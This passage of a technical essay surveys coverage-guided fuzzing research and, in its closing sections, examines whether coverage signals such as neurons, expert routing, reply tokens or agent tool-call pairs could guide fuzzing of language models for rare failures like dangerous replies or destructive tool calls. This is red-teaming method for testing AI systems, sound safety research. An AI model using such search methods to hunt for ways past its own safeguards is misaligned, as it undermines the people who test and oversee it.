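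Lehman and Stanley demonstrated the same effect without any code coverage, in their experiment with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steers each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm varies the networks. The two versions of the algorithm differed only in the reward, which in both cases depended only on where the robot ended up. One version rewarded ending close to the exit. The other rewarded ending far from where other robots had ended, using the average distance to the k nearest earlier endpoints:

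ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new robot's behavior, and each μ is one of its nearest neighbors among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones that were unusual when they appeared. In the harder of two mazes, the search for novelty found a robot that reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs of the search. The search for closeness succeeded in 3 runs and random selection in 4, so rewarding closeness was no better than choosing robots at random in that maze. In the easier maze, the searches for novelty and closeness always succeeded, but closeness took 56,334 trials on average and novelty 18,274.

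The maze keeps a search for novelty from wandering forever. There are infinitely many possible networks, but each leaves its robot somewhere inside the maze, and once robots have ended up in all the nearby corners, only a robot that goes further counts as new. A program constrains a fuzzer in a similar way. Possible inputs are practically unlimited, but a program has a few thousand edges, and an input can reach the deeper ones only after passing the checks in front of them.

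On 4 of the 25 programs, however, Fioraldi and colleagues found the most bugs with the climbing rule alone, and all four differences were statistically significant. One of these programs was the PHP interpreter. The climbing fuzzer's coverage of PHP hardly grew, because the inputs it saved went through the same code as the starting files, so it was effectively a blind fuzzer. The team's explanation is that PHP's bugs lie in code the starting files already reach, behind conditions that take many attempts to satisfy. Meanwhile, the other two fuzzers spent their time exploring a very large program. Blind repetition near a good starting file can therefore find more bugs than exploration when the bugs are close by, though a tester rarely knows beforehand whether they are.

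The journal version, *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop* (2023), covers all nine experiments, including ones on scheduling, input trimming and collisions in AFL's coverage map. It concludes that some of AFL's design choices improve bug finding or coverage, while others mainly help usability and reliability.

### The cost of a signal that is too fine

The team's other early experiment removed AFL's hit counts, so the fuzzer recorded whether a run took an edge but not how often. The simplified version scored 88.09 on bugs and normal AFL scored 74.36, although the team had expected removing the counts to hurt. A few programs account for most of the gap. Normal AFL had the higher median on 6 of the 25 programs, significantly on 2, and the simplified version had the higher median on 5, significantly on 4.

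Fioraldi and colleagues measured coverage on a separate set of 22 programs, where normal AFL scored 99.63 and AFL without hit counts scored 97.99. That difference is far less than the 25 percent gain in edges that hit counts gave Zalewski on patch, and it is small enough for measurement problems to matter. Holl, Weiß and Borgolte (2026) examined how FuzzBench measures coverage and found issues at every stage that could affect the reported numbers. Fioraldi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the overall effect of hit counts is positive, which their bug scores do not support. Their advice to run one fuzzer without hit counts when running several in parallel is better founded.

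More detailed feedback can hurt because each new distinction adds inputs to the corpus. Hit counts give every edge up to eight states instead of one, and many of the inputs they add are nearly identical. On grok, an image decompressor, the version without hit counts found more code and more bugs, which suggests that normal AFL spent its time mutating inputs that were nowhere near unexplored code.

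A rough calculation shows when a finer signal helps. A signal that registers the first correct byte of a two-byte check cuts the runs needed to pass it from 65,536 to 512, a factor of 128. The gain disappears if the signal also makes the corpus 128 times larger and the fuzzer divides its time equally among the inputs. New edges account for only 10 to 30 percent of a typical AFL corpus, so hit counts make the corpus roughly three to ten times larger. This growth is worthwhile if the number of loop iterations tracks progress through a password, but it slows the fuzzer without helping if the loop only counts pixels.

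Wang, Duan and colleagues, in *Be Sensitive and Collaborative* (2019), put this trade-off in formal terms. A bug-triggering input is the end of a chain of mutated inputs, and the fuzzer loses the chain if it discards any link. They call a coverage measure's ability to preserve such chains its sensitivity. Write C(P, I) for what a measure C records when program P runs on input I. Measure C₁ is more sensitive than C₂ if two conditions hold:

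1. For every program, any two inputs that look the same to C₁ also look the same to C₂.
2. For at least one program, there are two inputs that look the same to C₂ and different to C₁.

By this definition, edge coverage is more sensitive than block coverage. The paper then extends edge coverage in three ways, by adding the chain of function calls that led to the edge, the edges just before it, or the memory addresses that the program read or wrote. None of these is more sensitive than another, because for any pair one can construct a program and two inputs that only one of the measures distinguishes. If a measure included more and more of the preceding edges, it would eventually record whole execution paths, and the fuzzer would save practically every input to its corpus.

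The definition ranks measures by what they can distinguish, not by how many bugs they find in a day. To compare them in practice, the team built six finer measures into AFL and ran them on 221 programs. Many of the finer measures found more bugs than AFL's own, and found them sooner. But each tended to find a different set of bugs, the best-performing measure changed during the runs, and none beat all the others. The team attributes this to limited time, because a more sensitive measure selects more inputs and the fuzzer may not get to mutate them all properly.

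### Useful inputs that add no coverage

Edge coverage also makes the opposite error of treating inputs as equivalent when one is much closer to a bug. Google's security research team, Project Zero (2026), gives an example from libxslt, a library that transforms XML documents. Triggering one of its bugs requires, among other things, passing the result of `document()` to `generate-id()`. Suppose the corpus has one input that calls `document()` and another that calls `generate-id()`. Together they cover all the code that the crashing input covers. If a mutation puts both calls in one input, that input covers no new edges, so the fuzzer discards it even though it is one step from the crash.

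If the bug requires two chained calls, a fuzzer will still find it eventually by combining inputs at random. With three or more, the number of attempts needed climbs quickly and coverage doesn't help, just as it doesn't when a program checks a four-letter word in a single comparison. Project Zero suggests that a fuzzer that writes each file from scratch, without feedback, might find this particular bug as easily.

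Schiller and colleagues (2025) call the general problem input shadowing in *Novelty Not Found*. The fuzzer adds the first input that takes an edge to the corpus and discards later inputs that take the same edge unless they add other new coverage. Later mutations therefore build on an input that arrived first largely by luck. When the team ran the same fuzzer on the same program several times, the runs covered overlapping code but differed in how often they executed each block.

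Their remedy is to restart the fuzzer periodically so that different inputs can be first. Across 15 programs, restarts raised coverage on average, helped find more bugs and triggered them more reliably. In a thesis that builds on this work, Schiller (2026) argues that such small changes can outperform increasingly complex algorithms.

Project Zero arrived at a similar method independently of any theory of novelty. Each fuzzing process starts with an empty corpus and works alone for a set time. It then exchanges inputs with a server that stores what earlier processes found, continues on the combined corpus for the same length of time, and shuts down. A new process then starts with an empty corpus. In week-long tests on an old version of libxslt, two ordinary sessions found 5 and 2 unique crashes. Sessions that restarted the process found more crashes than either and found them sooner, and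 a set time of one hour worked better than ten minutes. These results agree with the larger study, but they are weak evidence because they come from one program, with only two ordinary sessions and one session for each restart interval, and the two ordinary sessions differed widely despite having the same setup.

Restarting the fuzzer only gives it a new set of saved inputs, some of which may happen to be better starting points. The coverage signal is as coarse as before. To deliberately keep the file with both function calls, a fuzzer would need a signal that detects data passing from one function to the other.

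### Mazes and Super Mario

In The Fuzzing Book's maze, each tile was a separate function, so edge coverage recorded which tiles an input had reached. Programmers would normally store the position in two variables, x and y, and use the same few lines of code for every move. In that version, one step in each direction covers nearly every edge, and reaching a new part of the maze adds no coverage. *Who the Fuzz Cares About Code Coverage?* (Borgolte, 2026) compares code coverage to a record of which rooms in a building someone has entered, with no note of what they carried in or out.

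IJON (2020) lets a tester correct this by hand, by adding a short annotation to the program's source code that names the variables that matter. The fuzzer then treats each new combination of their values as new coverage. With x and y annotated, the fuzzer adds any input that reaches a new tile to its corpus, so it can solve the maze one step at a time.

*SandPuppy*, by Paliath, Trickel and colleagues, automates the choice of variables to use as feedback. The tool first fuzzes the program for an hour while logging the values of its integer variables. It drops constants and yes-or-no flags, then looks for three kinds among the rest: variables that take one of a fixed set of values, such as a message type; counters; and pairs that change together, such as coordinates. It adds a suitable form of feedback for each kind. On the programs the team checked, it picked out every variable that had been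 annotated by hand in *IJON*.

The best-known test uses a version of Super Mario Bros. that IJON adapted for fuzzing, in which the input controls Mario. With three runs per level and up to 200 hours for each run, AFL finished only 4 of the 32 levels even once. SandPuppy finished 30, and IJON is reported to have finished 28. On the opening level, AFL got 69 percent of the way in its median run, while SandPuppy finished in a median of 28 hours.

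SandPuppy runs several differently instrumented copies of the game in parallel and shares inputs between them, which probably accounts for some of its lead over AFL. Its feedback was also partly directed. Most solutions came from a version that kept an input if it reached a higher value of one coordinate than earlier inputs had for the same value of the other. The way forward in the game is usually to the right, so rewarding a larger horizontal position comes close to scoring progress toward the exit. In one of the two levels that SandPuppy never finished, Mario repeatedly got stuck in a dead end, much like the robots that Lehman and Stanley rewarded for being close to the goal.

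Exposing variables also helped on ordinary software, though by less. The team fuzzed PcapPlusPlus, a library for reading network traffic, giving each tool equal time and computing power. Together the tools found 11 previously unknown bugs. SandPuppy found 10 of them, the laf-intel method found 9, and AFL found 3. The difference between 10 and 9 could easily be chance. One of the two bugs that only SandPuppy found is more informative, because every fuzzer had run the faulty code, but only SandPuppy ran it with a length variable at a value that overflowed the allocated memory.

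The same paper reports a test that switched each kind of feedback on and off. On libtpms, which emulates a security chip and responds to sequences of commands, the fuzzer found 43,073 distinct command sequences using only feedback that rewards new sequences of a variable's values. It found 13,964 in the regular configuration and 1,013 when sequence feedback was removed. This measure favored sequence feedback because it counted nearly the same thing the feedback rewards. But the drop from 43,073 to 13,964 suggests that the other kinds of feedback diluted the search. The order reversed on the image library libpng, where the fuzzer reached 34.47 percent of blocks without sequence feedback, 32.13 percent in the regular configuration and 31.80 percent with sequence feedback alone.

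Any feedback signal sorts inputs into classes, and a fuzzer keeps roughly one input from each. If the classes are too coarse, the input it keeps may not represent the ones it discards well, and reaching the next class may take too many simultaneous changes. If they are too fine, the fuzzer keeps thousands of inputs whose differences don't help it find anything new. A useful signal separates inputs when the difference changes what a few more mutations can reach, and otherwise groups them together.

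That line falls in different places for different programs, as the opposite results on libtpms and libpng show, so testers often run several signals side by side. Wang, Duan and colleagues let fuzzers with different coverage measures exchange inputs. On programs from a 2016 hacking contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, the combined fuzzers crashed at least as many as Driller, which pairs AFL with a solver that finds inputs that will pass a check. The combined fuzzers also used less computing power.

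## Whether more coverage means more bugs: correlations and field records

Experiments that switch one kind of feedback on or off show what that feedback adds over a day or a week on a few dozen programs. They reveal less about the bugs that remain after years of fuzzing, or about whether the fuzzer that covers the most code also finds the most bugs. Both questions depend on the difference between running a faulty line and triggering its bug.

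### Reaching a bug and triggering it

Borgolte illustrates the difference with a loop that copies an input into a buffer, a reserved block of memory. In outline:

```
1  reserve room for 10 bytes
2  for each byte of the input:
3      copy it into the next place in the buffer
```

The program doesn't check the input's length. Ten bytes fit, but with eleven the program writes the last byte over whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker can sometimes use such an overflow to take control of it. The program takes the same jumps for both inputs, and AFL's counts don't separate them because 10 and 11 rounds fall into the same bucket.

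This bug is easy to hit by luck, since inserting one byte into a ten-byte input is enough. Overflowing a 10,000-byte buffer would be much harder. AFL's last bucket starts at 128 rounds, so the fuzzer would not count growth from 128 bytes to 9,000 as progress. Its trimming step would even make the overflow harder to reach by shortening long files.

Suppose a fraction r of a fuzzer's inputs reach the faulty line, and a fraction t of those also meet the condition that triggers the bug. The fuzzer then needs 1/(r × t) runs on average to trigger it. If r is one in a thousand and t is one in a million, the fuzzer needs a billion runs, or 12 days at 1,000 runs a second. Coverage feedback mostly raises r. Once the fuzzer has saved an input that reaches the line, the remaining wait falls to about a million runs, or 17 minutes, if most mutations of that input still reach the line. Coverage feedback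 raises t only if the condition is split into steps with their own branches.

Magma is a set of real programs into which researchers have put back previously fixed bugs. According to *The Impact of Magma* (2026), a small check beside each bug records separately whether a run reached the faulty code and whether it met the condition that triggers the bug.

### Test suites of equal size

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied the same two stages in test suites, the collections of checks that developers write for their own programs. They drew 31,000 random subsets of the tests for five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines, with 1,000 subsets at each of several sizes for each program. They used a tool to make thousands of faulty copies of each program, called mutants, through small edits such as reversing a condition or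 removing a call. A suite detects a mutant if at least one of the suite's tests fails on it.

Each suite got two scores. The raw score is the share of all detectable mutants that the suite detected. The normalized score counts only mutants in code that the suite ran, so it measures how thoroughly the suite tests what it reaches. For example, if mutants are spread evenly, a suite that covers 50 percent of the code and detects 80 percent of the mutants there has a raw score of 40 percent. A suite that covers 60 percent and detects 70 percent of the mutants there has a higher raw score, 42 percent, although it tests the code it reaches less thoroughly.

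The correlation measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 if the suite with more coverage always detects more mutants, 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if the order is always reversed. When suites of all sizes were pooled, τ between coverage and the raw score was between 0.79 and 0.95 in the five programs. But bigger suites cover more code and detect more mutants because they contain more tests. Among suites of equal size, τ for the date library Joda Time fell from at least 0.80 to practically zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. In general, coverage correlated moderately with the raw score and weakly with the normalized score, so it was a better guide to how much code a suite tested than to how well the suite tested it.

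According to *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022), Holmes, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) saw the grouping of suites by size as a serious threat to this study's validity, and their own experiments indicated a very strong correlation. One difficulty is that large suites of the same size can overlap heavily. Joda Time has 3,857 tests, so two random sets of 3,000 share about 2,300 of them. Such suites have nearly the same coverage, which leaves little variation for detecting a correlation. This is less of a problem for suites of three or ten tests, which rarely overlap.

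Test suites are also an imperfect guide to fuzzing. A suite may run a line a few times with values its developer chose, while a fuzzer may run it millions of times with different data.

### Ranking fuzzers by coverage and by bugs

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman tested directly whether more coverage means more bugs in fuzzing by running each of ten fuzzers 20 times on each of 24 programs, for 23 hours per run. They took the programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, and chose versions known to have many bugs. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports. Software grouped these into 409 apparent bugs, which two engineers sorted by hand into 235 distinct ones.

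The rank correlation between branches covered and bugs found averaged 0.91 over the 17 programs in the analysis. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the team calculated the correlation from measurements taken every 15 minutes during the runs, and the running totals of branches and bugs can never fall. Two totals that rise together over a day will correlate strongly even if they have little to do with each other.

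Coverage predicts bug finding less well when fuzzers are compared with one another. When the team ranked the ten fuzzers on each program by coverage and again by bugs, the two rankings had a correlation of only about 0.50. For the average pair of fuzzers that differed significantly on both measures, coverage and bug counts favored different fuzzers on 10 to 20 percent of the programs. *UNIFUZZ* (2020), an earlier comparison, has similar cases. On the network tool tcpdump, the fuzzer MOPT covered the most lines, but QSYM found the most bugs.

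Coverage may be a mediocre measure of bug finding, or bug counts may be so noisy that nothing could agree with them well. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the second possibility with a method from psychology, where researchers check a questionnaire by comparing the results from two halves of its questions. They split the test programs at random into two halves, ranked the fuzzers separately on each half, and measured how well the rankings agreed, averaging over up to 10,000 splits. They used nine fuzzers on FuzzBench, with data from the 2022 study, and eight on Magma.

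| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | Agreement, FuzzBench | Agreement, Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| by coverage | by coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| by bugs | by bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| by coverage | by bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, a fuzzer's coverage on one set of programs predicted how well it found bugs on another set better than its bug finding on the first set did. On Magma, which has more known bugs per program, coverage and bug finding were about equally good predictors. When each set contained only one program, the agreement between FuzzBench rankings of fuzzers by bugs found was 0.07, so the ranking on one program barely predicted the ranking on another.

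A standard correction estimates how well two measures would correlate if neither were noisy. It divides their observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For Magma this gives 0.61 / √(0.78 × 0.60), or about 0.9. For FuzzBench it gives a little over 1, which is impossible for a true correlation, so such estimates are rough with eight or nine fuzzers. Still, noise in the bug counts could account for most of the disagreement that Böhme and colleagues found.

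These results support using coverage to compare fuzzers across a range of programs, but they don't show that coverage-guided fuzzing finds every kind of bug. FuzzBench counts only bugs that at least one of the fuzzers found, and Magma uses bugs that people had already discovered, so a bug that coverage-guided fuzzers consistently miss is likely to be missing from the data too. Nearly all the fuzzers in these comparisons use coverage as feedback, so the studies don't show how much coverage guidance helps.

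### OSS-Fuzz and the plateau

By May 2025, OSS-Fuzz had helped find over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects, according to ccm-design-engineer's *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects*, a summary of the service's documentation. Its fuzzers, which include libFuzzer and AFL++, are coverage-guided, so the method does find bugs in software that people use. The total doesn't show how many of those bugs a blind fuzzer would have found on the same machines, because nobody ran one for comparison.

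Coverage gains on any one program slow quickly. Böhme and colleagues found that most of the branches their fuzzers covered in 23 hours had already been covered after 15 minutes, partly because the fuzzers started from good sample files. Borgolte says modern fuzzers stop gaining coverage after about 48 hours, and illustrates this with one program, openthread. That is weak evidence for a general figure, but a similar slowdown would be expected if the remaining branches required inputs that are hard to guess, because another two days of fuzzing would only reach branches that are half as likely to be hit.

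Bugs can keep appearing after coverage has levelled off. Böhme and colleagues cite an experiment with random testing in which more than half the bugs turned up in the last two thirds of the run, while branch coverage rose only from 90 to 94 percent. In their own data, too, each further step in coverage came with a proportionally larger rise in bugs. By then the fuzzers were mostly running old code with new data, which improves their chances of triggering bugs in code they had already reached.

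Some bugs survive because no fuzzer ever ran the code. A fuzzer tests a library through a harness, a small program that passes the generated input to particular functions, so it can only reach code that those functions run. In 2024 Google reported a memory error in the encryption library OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. According to The Hacker News (2024), Google considered it impossible to find with the existing human-written harnesses. Harnesses written by language models had by then added coverage of over 370,000 lines of code across 272 projects. Low coverage was a useful warning in such cases, but Google noted that covering a function's lines does not guarantee that the function is free of bugs.

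### Data coverage

Two recent fuzzers get past the plateau by recording data as well as jumps. Both teams call their signal "data coverage", but they measure different things.

*Data Coverage for Guided Fuzzing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents WingFuzz, a fuzzer that tracks which of a program's built-in constants a run uses. Many programs keep much of their logic in tables of constants. The packet-capture library libpcap, for example, reads filter expressions with a short loop that looks up its next state in a table. The loop has only a few branches, which a fuzzer covers almost at once, but the table describes 1,780 states. WingFuzz treats each newly used table entry as new coverage, so it can work through the states one at a time. When a program compares a value with a constant, WingFuzz estimates how many bits of the constant the processor needed to decide the result. This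 gives credit for partial matches, much as value profiling does.

Adding this signal to libFuzzer raised its coverage by 14 percent on average over 16 programs. The gains were large on programs built around tables and text, such as the database SQLite (58 percent), but coverage fell slightly on the compression library zlib, which uses few interesting constants. In a separate test on SQLite, a version guided only by tables and other stored constants, with no code coverage feedback, reached 92 percent of the best coverage any version achieved.

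WingFuzz also found 28 previously unknown bugs in projects that OSS-Fuzz was already testing. Two were in Little CMS, a color-management library used by Chromium and Firefox, and had gone unnoticed for 14 years. They involved a file format made of keys and values. Every key passes through the same comparison function, so a fuzzer that records jumps can't distinguish them. The other 26 were in Serenity OS, an operating system that OSS-Fuzz had tested for more than two years. In a direct comparison there, with the same starting files and 23 hours for each fuzzer, WingFuzz found 26 bugs, AFL++ found 4 and plain libFuzzer found none. Only six of the 26 were memory errors. Most were failed assertions, which are checks the developers had written into the code.

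*StorFuzz* (Weiß, Holl and Borgolte, 2026) tracks the values that a program writes to memory as it runs, pairing a shortened version of each value with the place in the code that wrote it. It concentrates on data that the program keeps for a long time, ignores constants, and tries to skip pointers, which hold memory addresses. The idea is that a program's state, meaning whatever it retains from earlier input, has to be somewhere in its data. Two runs can take the same jumps and leave the program in different states, and StorFuzz keeps an input for each.

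The StorFuzz evaluation started with corpora from months of fuzzing by OSS-Fuzz. LibAFL, a conventional fuzzer, ran on them until it stopped making progress, and StorFuzz then added inputs that produced new data. Ordinary fuzzers that continued from the enlarged corpora reached new code. StorFuzz did significantly better than both LibAFL and DDFuzz, another fuzzer guided by data, on 11 of 23 programs, and equally well on the other 12. It found 50 new bugs in seven OSS-Fuzz projects, including the video player VLC and the PHP interpreter. One of the VLC bugs dated from 2011, even though the project had been on OSS-Fuzz for over four years. In another case, OSS-Fuzz had been running the faulty code but had never put the program in the state that triggers the bug.

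The bug counts are somewhat weak evidence because, except on Serenity OS, there is no figure for what a conventional fuzzer would have found in the same extra time. A new fuzzer of almost any design will find some bugs that the old ones missed, and because of input shadowing, even restarting the same fuzzer can do so. The improvement in coverage is stronger evidence for StorFuzz, because its signal does not reward coverage directly.

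### Bugs that language models found by reading code

In 2026, language models began finding bugs in heavily fuzzed software. In February, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic announced that the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 could find many serious vulnerabilities. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) put the total at more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in well-tested open-source software. In two weeks the model also found 22 in the Firefox browser, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. In April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a stronger Anthropic model. According to daily.dev's summary, that model found a 16-year-old vulnerability in the video library FFmpeg, in H.264 code that fuzzers had run many times.

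Borgolte considers whether models are fundamentally better at finding bugs, or whether fuzzers could have found these bugs if people had applied them properly. He favors the second explanation and discusses two examples from Anthropic's February post. In one, developers had added a length check to a function's caller in one file, and the model noticed that a caller in another file lacked it. Borgolte suspects that the harness never explored that second path well, and perhaps that the fuzzer had no feedback on the values involved. In the other, a library for writing GIF images assumed that compressed data is always smaller than the original, which is nearly always true. A fuzzer that tracked only branches would not keep an image for compressing badly. One that kept inputs for producing new sizes might have gradually reached an image whose compressed data was larger than the original.

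Independent evidence supports the view that fuzzing had been badly applied. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* lists 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, most of them found by auditing OSS-Fuzz harnesses. Repairing broken harnesses exposed two old library bugs, one of which had been in OpenSSL for 25 years.

But even if a better fuzzer could reach a bug, finding it by reading the code may take much less work. The model in the first example used the fact that a developer had thought a check necessary somewhere else, which no run of the program would show. It could then get to the faulty call without the intermediate inputs that a fuzzer needs. Borgolte concedes that fuzzing would not necessarily find these bugs more efficiently, though he notes that models use a lot of resources.

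Both explanations can be true, since a fuzzer with a better signal could find a bug that is still easier to find by reading the code. One test would be to give a model and a data-coverage fuzzer the same old versions of a set of programs, with equal budgets, and count the bugs that both find. If the fuzzer found most of the model's bugs, better feedback would be the obvious remedy. If it found few of them, reading would count as a different kind of search, which would miss some bugs of its own.

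### Coverage as a proxy

Coverage is a proxy for how much of a program's code the tests have had a chance to examine. When coverage is low, a fuzzer is almost certain to miss bugs, because it can't trigger a bug in code it never runs. As coverage rises, a larger share of the remaining bugs depend on things coverage doesn't measure, such as a length, a table entry, or state the program keeps from earlier input.

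A signal can therefore guide a fuzzer well even if it is a poor measure of the fuzzer's results. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) recommends judging fuzzers primarily by the bugs they find, with coverage as a secondary measure, because there is no "fundamental" reason why maximizing coverage should find bugs. Böhme and colleagues agree that an evaluation should report both, but still call coverage an excellent objective for the fuzzer itself, since bugs are too rare to guide the search. Coverage only has to identify inputs worth varying, which it can do even if the final total is a weak indicator of which fuzzer found more bugs.

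Coverage also becomes a weaker proxy for bugs as people optimize for it. Borgolte invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target. For example, a fuzzer can raise its coverage by exploring code that reports errors in malformed input, where there may be few bugs to find. Borgolte expects the problem to grow as developers move to memory-safe languages, which prevent most overflows. The remaining bugs will more often be logic errors, such as a program accepting a message at the wrong point in an exchange. Coverage may not register the unusual sequence of messages, and the program may not crash, so even a fuzzer that produced the sequence would need a separate rule to detect the error.

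## Which properties of the coverage signal a language model shares

Coverage is a useful guide for fuzzing because of how programs compute. Language models compute differently, so we need to check separately whether they share each property that makes coverage useful.

| Property | Program with edge coverage | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete events | A run takes a jump or does not | Few in the network itself; some in expert routing, replies and tool calls |
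| New events are rare | About one mutated input in 16,000 | Almost none or almost all, depending on what the tester counts |
| Low cost | About 1,000 runs a second on one processor core | About 38 short replies a second from a small model on one graphics processor |
| Repeatability | Usually | Only with special software, which is slower |
| Small changes keep progress | Often | Partly, and tokens interact more in larger models |
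| Progress visible with no target named | Yes | Not from log-probabilities |

### Nearly the same arithmetic on every prompt

Most language models are transformers, which turn each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes a token's list with those of earlier tokens, and a small neural network then transforms each list separately. Both steps multiply the lists by weights, which are numbers set during training, and apply a few standard functions. After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's list by one more table of weights to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

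A new prompt changes the numbers a language model computes with but hardly changes the operations it performs. The software that runs the model contains branches, but they mostly depend on things other than the prompt's content. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the software chooses among several ways of adding up numbers based on how many requests it is processing together. A fuzzer that recorded this software's edge coverage would save prompts for being unusually long or for arriving when the server was busy. Requests of the same length for a bread recipe and a bomb recipe would follow nearly the same branches.

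A tester who wants events that vary with the content of a prompt has to look at the values the model computes. The usual candidate is the neuron, a single intermediate value computed by the small network in a layer. In some models, a neuron outputs exactly zero unless its input is positive, so it is naturally either on or off. In others, the output varies smoothly, and the tester has to choose a threshold above which the neuron counts as on.

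### One neuron or a thousand

A neuron with one threshold has two states, on and off. If it is on for half of all prompts, the first few prompts will produce both. If it is on for one prompt in a thousand, about a thousand random prompts will probably produce both. Treating each neuron separately therefore gives the fuzzer a short list of events, most of which it finds quickly.

Treating the neurons jointly has the opposite problem, because almost every prompt would count as new and the fuzzer would keep almost everything. A thousand neurons have 2^1000 possible on/off patterns, or about 10^301. If each neuron were on half the time, independently of the others, a tester would need about 10^150 prompts before two shared a pattern. Real neurons are correlated, but even if the whole pattern varied only as much as 40 independent coin flips, the first repeat would still take about a million prompts.

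Whole-path coverage of programs has the same flaw, which AFL++'s documentation calls "path explosion". AFL avoids it by recording individual jumps between two neighboring blocks. The question is whether a model has a comparable middle level between one neuron and all of them.

Coverage could be measured over pairs of neurons. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs with four states each, or about two million events, and a single prompt shows a quarter of them. If the neurons behaved like independent coin flips, nearly all of the first 40 prompts would add a new event, and hardly any would after the sixtieth. With groups of ten, prompts would keep adding new events until about the 55,000th, but almost every prompt up to then would add one, and there would be about 10^26 events to store. Larger groups only delay the switch from keeping almost every prompt to keeping almost none.

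Edges avoid this because some are far rarer than others and many lie behind checks that most inputs fail. In the sample status screen in AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach*, one input fills about 10 percent of the coverage map and the whole corpus fills 29 percent. A single input therefore covers about a third of what the fuzzer has reached, and reaching the rest takes luck or persistence.

Neurons also differ in how often they turn on, so the coin-flip calculation is too pessimistic. Suppose a failure requires a prompt with three features, say a particular language, subject and tone. Each feature occurs in one prompt in a thousand and turns on its own neuron. Finding all three together by chance takes a billion prompts. A fuzzer that recorded single neurons would soon have one prompt for each feature. But a prompt that combined two of the features would turn on no new neuron, so the fuzzer would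 discard it, as it would the XML file that makes both of the calls in Project Zero's example.

Recording pairs of neurons would save that prompt, but it would also save one for every irrelevant pair of rare neurons. A program with nested checks doesn't need pairs, because the second check runs only after the input passes the first. A model might not need them either if a neuron in a later layer turned on only when two earlier ones had. A model's design doesn't guarantee that such neurons exist on the way to a failure, so only experiments can show whether activation measures help. Past results on neuron coverage are direct evidence on that question.

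### Experts, words and tool calls

Some parts of a language model's operation are already discrete, so they need no threshold. Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer has multiple small networks instead of one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This routing is a real branch, because the software uses different weights for different tokens.

Suppose each layer has 128 experts and the router picks 8 for each token. There are 1.4 trillion possible sets of 8, so whole sets are too fine a signal. Single experts are too coarse. If the router spread its choices evenly, a 100-token prompt would have only a 0.16 percent chance of missing any given expert, so it would reach nearly all of them.

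The closest equivalent of an edge is a pair of experts, one in a layer and one in the next. There are 16,384 such pairs between two layers, and each token uses 64. With even routing, 100 tokens would cover about a third of the pairs and 1,000 tokens about 98 percent. Uneven routing would leave rare pairs uncovered for longer, which would help a fuzzer only if those pairs were related to failures.

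The words of a reply are also discrete, and anyone can read them without access to the model's internals. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs of neighboring tokens, so replies will keep producing new pairs for a very long time, most of them new for trivial reasons. A reply that mentions an unfamiliar town counts as much as one that gives dangerous instructions. Grouping replies by meaning would be more useful, but the tester would need a second model to do this and would have to decide how fine the groups should be.

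Agents, which are models that act through software tools, come closest to the structure of a program. An agent with 20 tools has 400 possible ordered pairs of consecutive calls, such as searching a mailbox and then deleting a message, and these pairs are easy to record. Some calls become possible only after others have succeeded, just as a program reaches some checks only after passing others. Many of the important failures in an agent are also tool calls.

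A record of which calls a model makes has the same weakness Borgolte describes in code coverage, which records what code ran but not the data it handled. Deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database may be the same call with different arguments. A tester could add selected arguments to the signal, as IJON's annotations add selected variables, but choosing which arguments to add requires some idea of what might go wrong.

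### The price of a day's fuzzing

One processor core that runs a program 1,000 times a second tests 86.4 million inputs a day. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest price at which a language model could reach a given test score. In mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science at $0.0004 per question. At that price, 86.4 million queries cost about $34,600. The same score cost 30 cents per question in January 2025, when that many queries would have cost $26 million.

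Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls 13-fold a year. If that continued, the same day of fuzzing would cost about $2,700 a year later and $200 the year after. The rate is uncertain, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from different methods that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. The rate is also for a fixed level of ability, whereas developers who want to test a new model before release have to run that model, whatever it costs, and usually a judge model as well. However, a fuzzer that only reads the model's activations or probabilities doesn't need to generate a reply.

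Thinking Machines Lab timed an eight-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on one graphics processor. The model produced 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each in 26 seconds, a rate of 3.3 million replies a day. Matching the single processor core's rate would take 26 graphics processors.

Reading a language model's activations takes little computation compared with running the model, since the software has to compute them anyway. AFL needed a coverage map it could scan in microseconds because many of the programs it tests finish in about a millisecond.

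The price per query matters much less if the signal works. In the earlier arithmetic, a failure that needs three pieces, each a one-in-a-million chance, takes about 3 million runs when a fuzzer can find the pieces one at a time. At $0.0004 each, those runs cost $1,200. Without a signal, the same failure takes 10^18 runs, which would cost $400 trillion. Expensive queries are therefore a much greater obstacle to blind search for rare failures than to guided search, but they also raise the cost of a signal that wastes runs on behavior that is new but irrelevant.

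### Different replies to the same prompt

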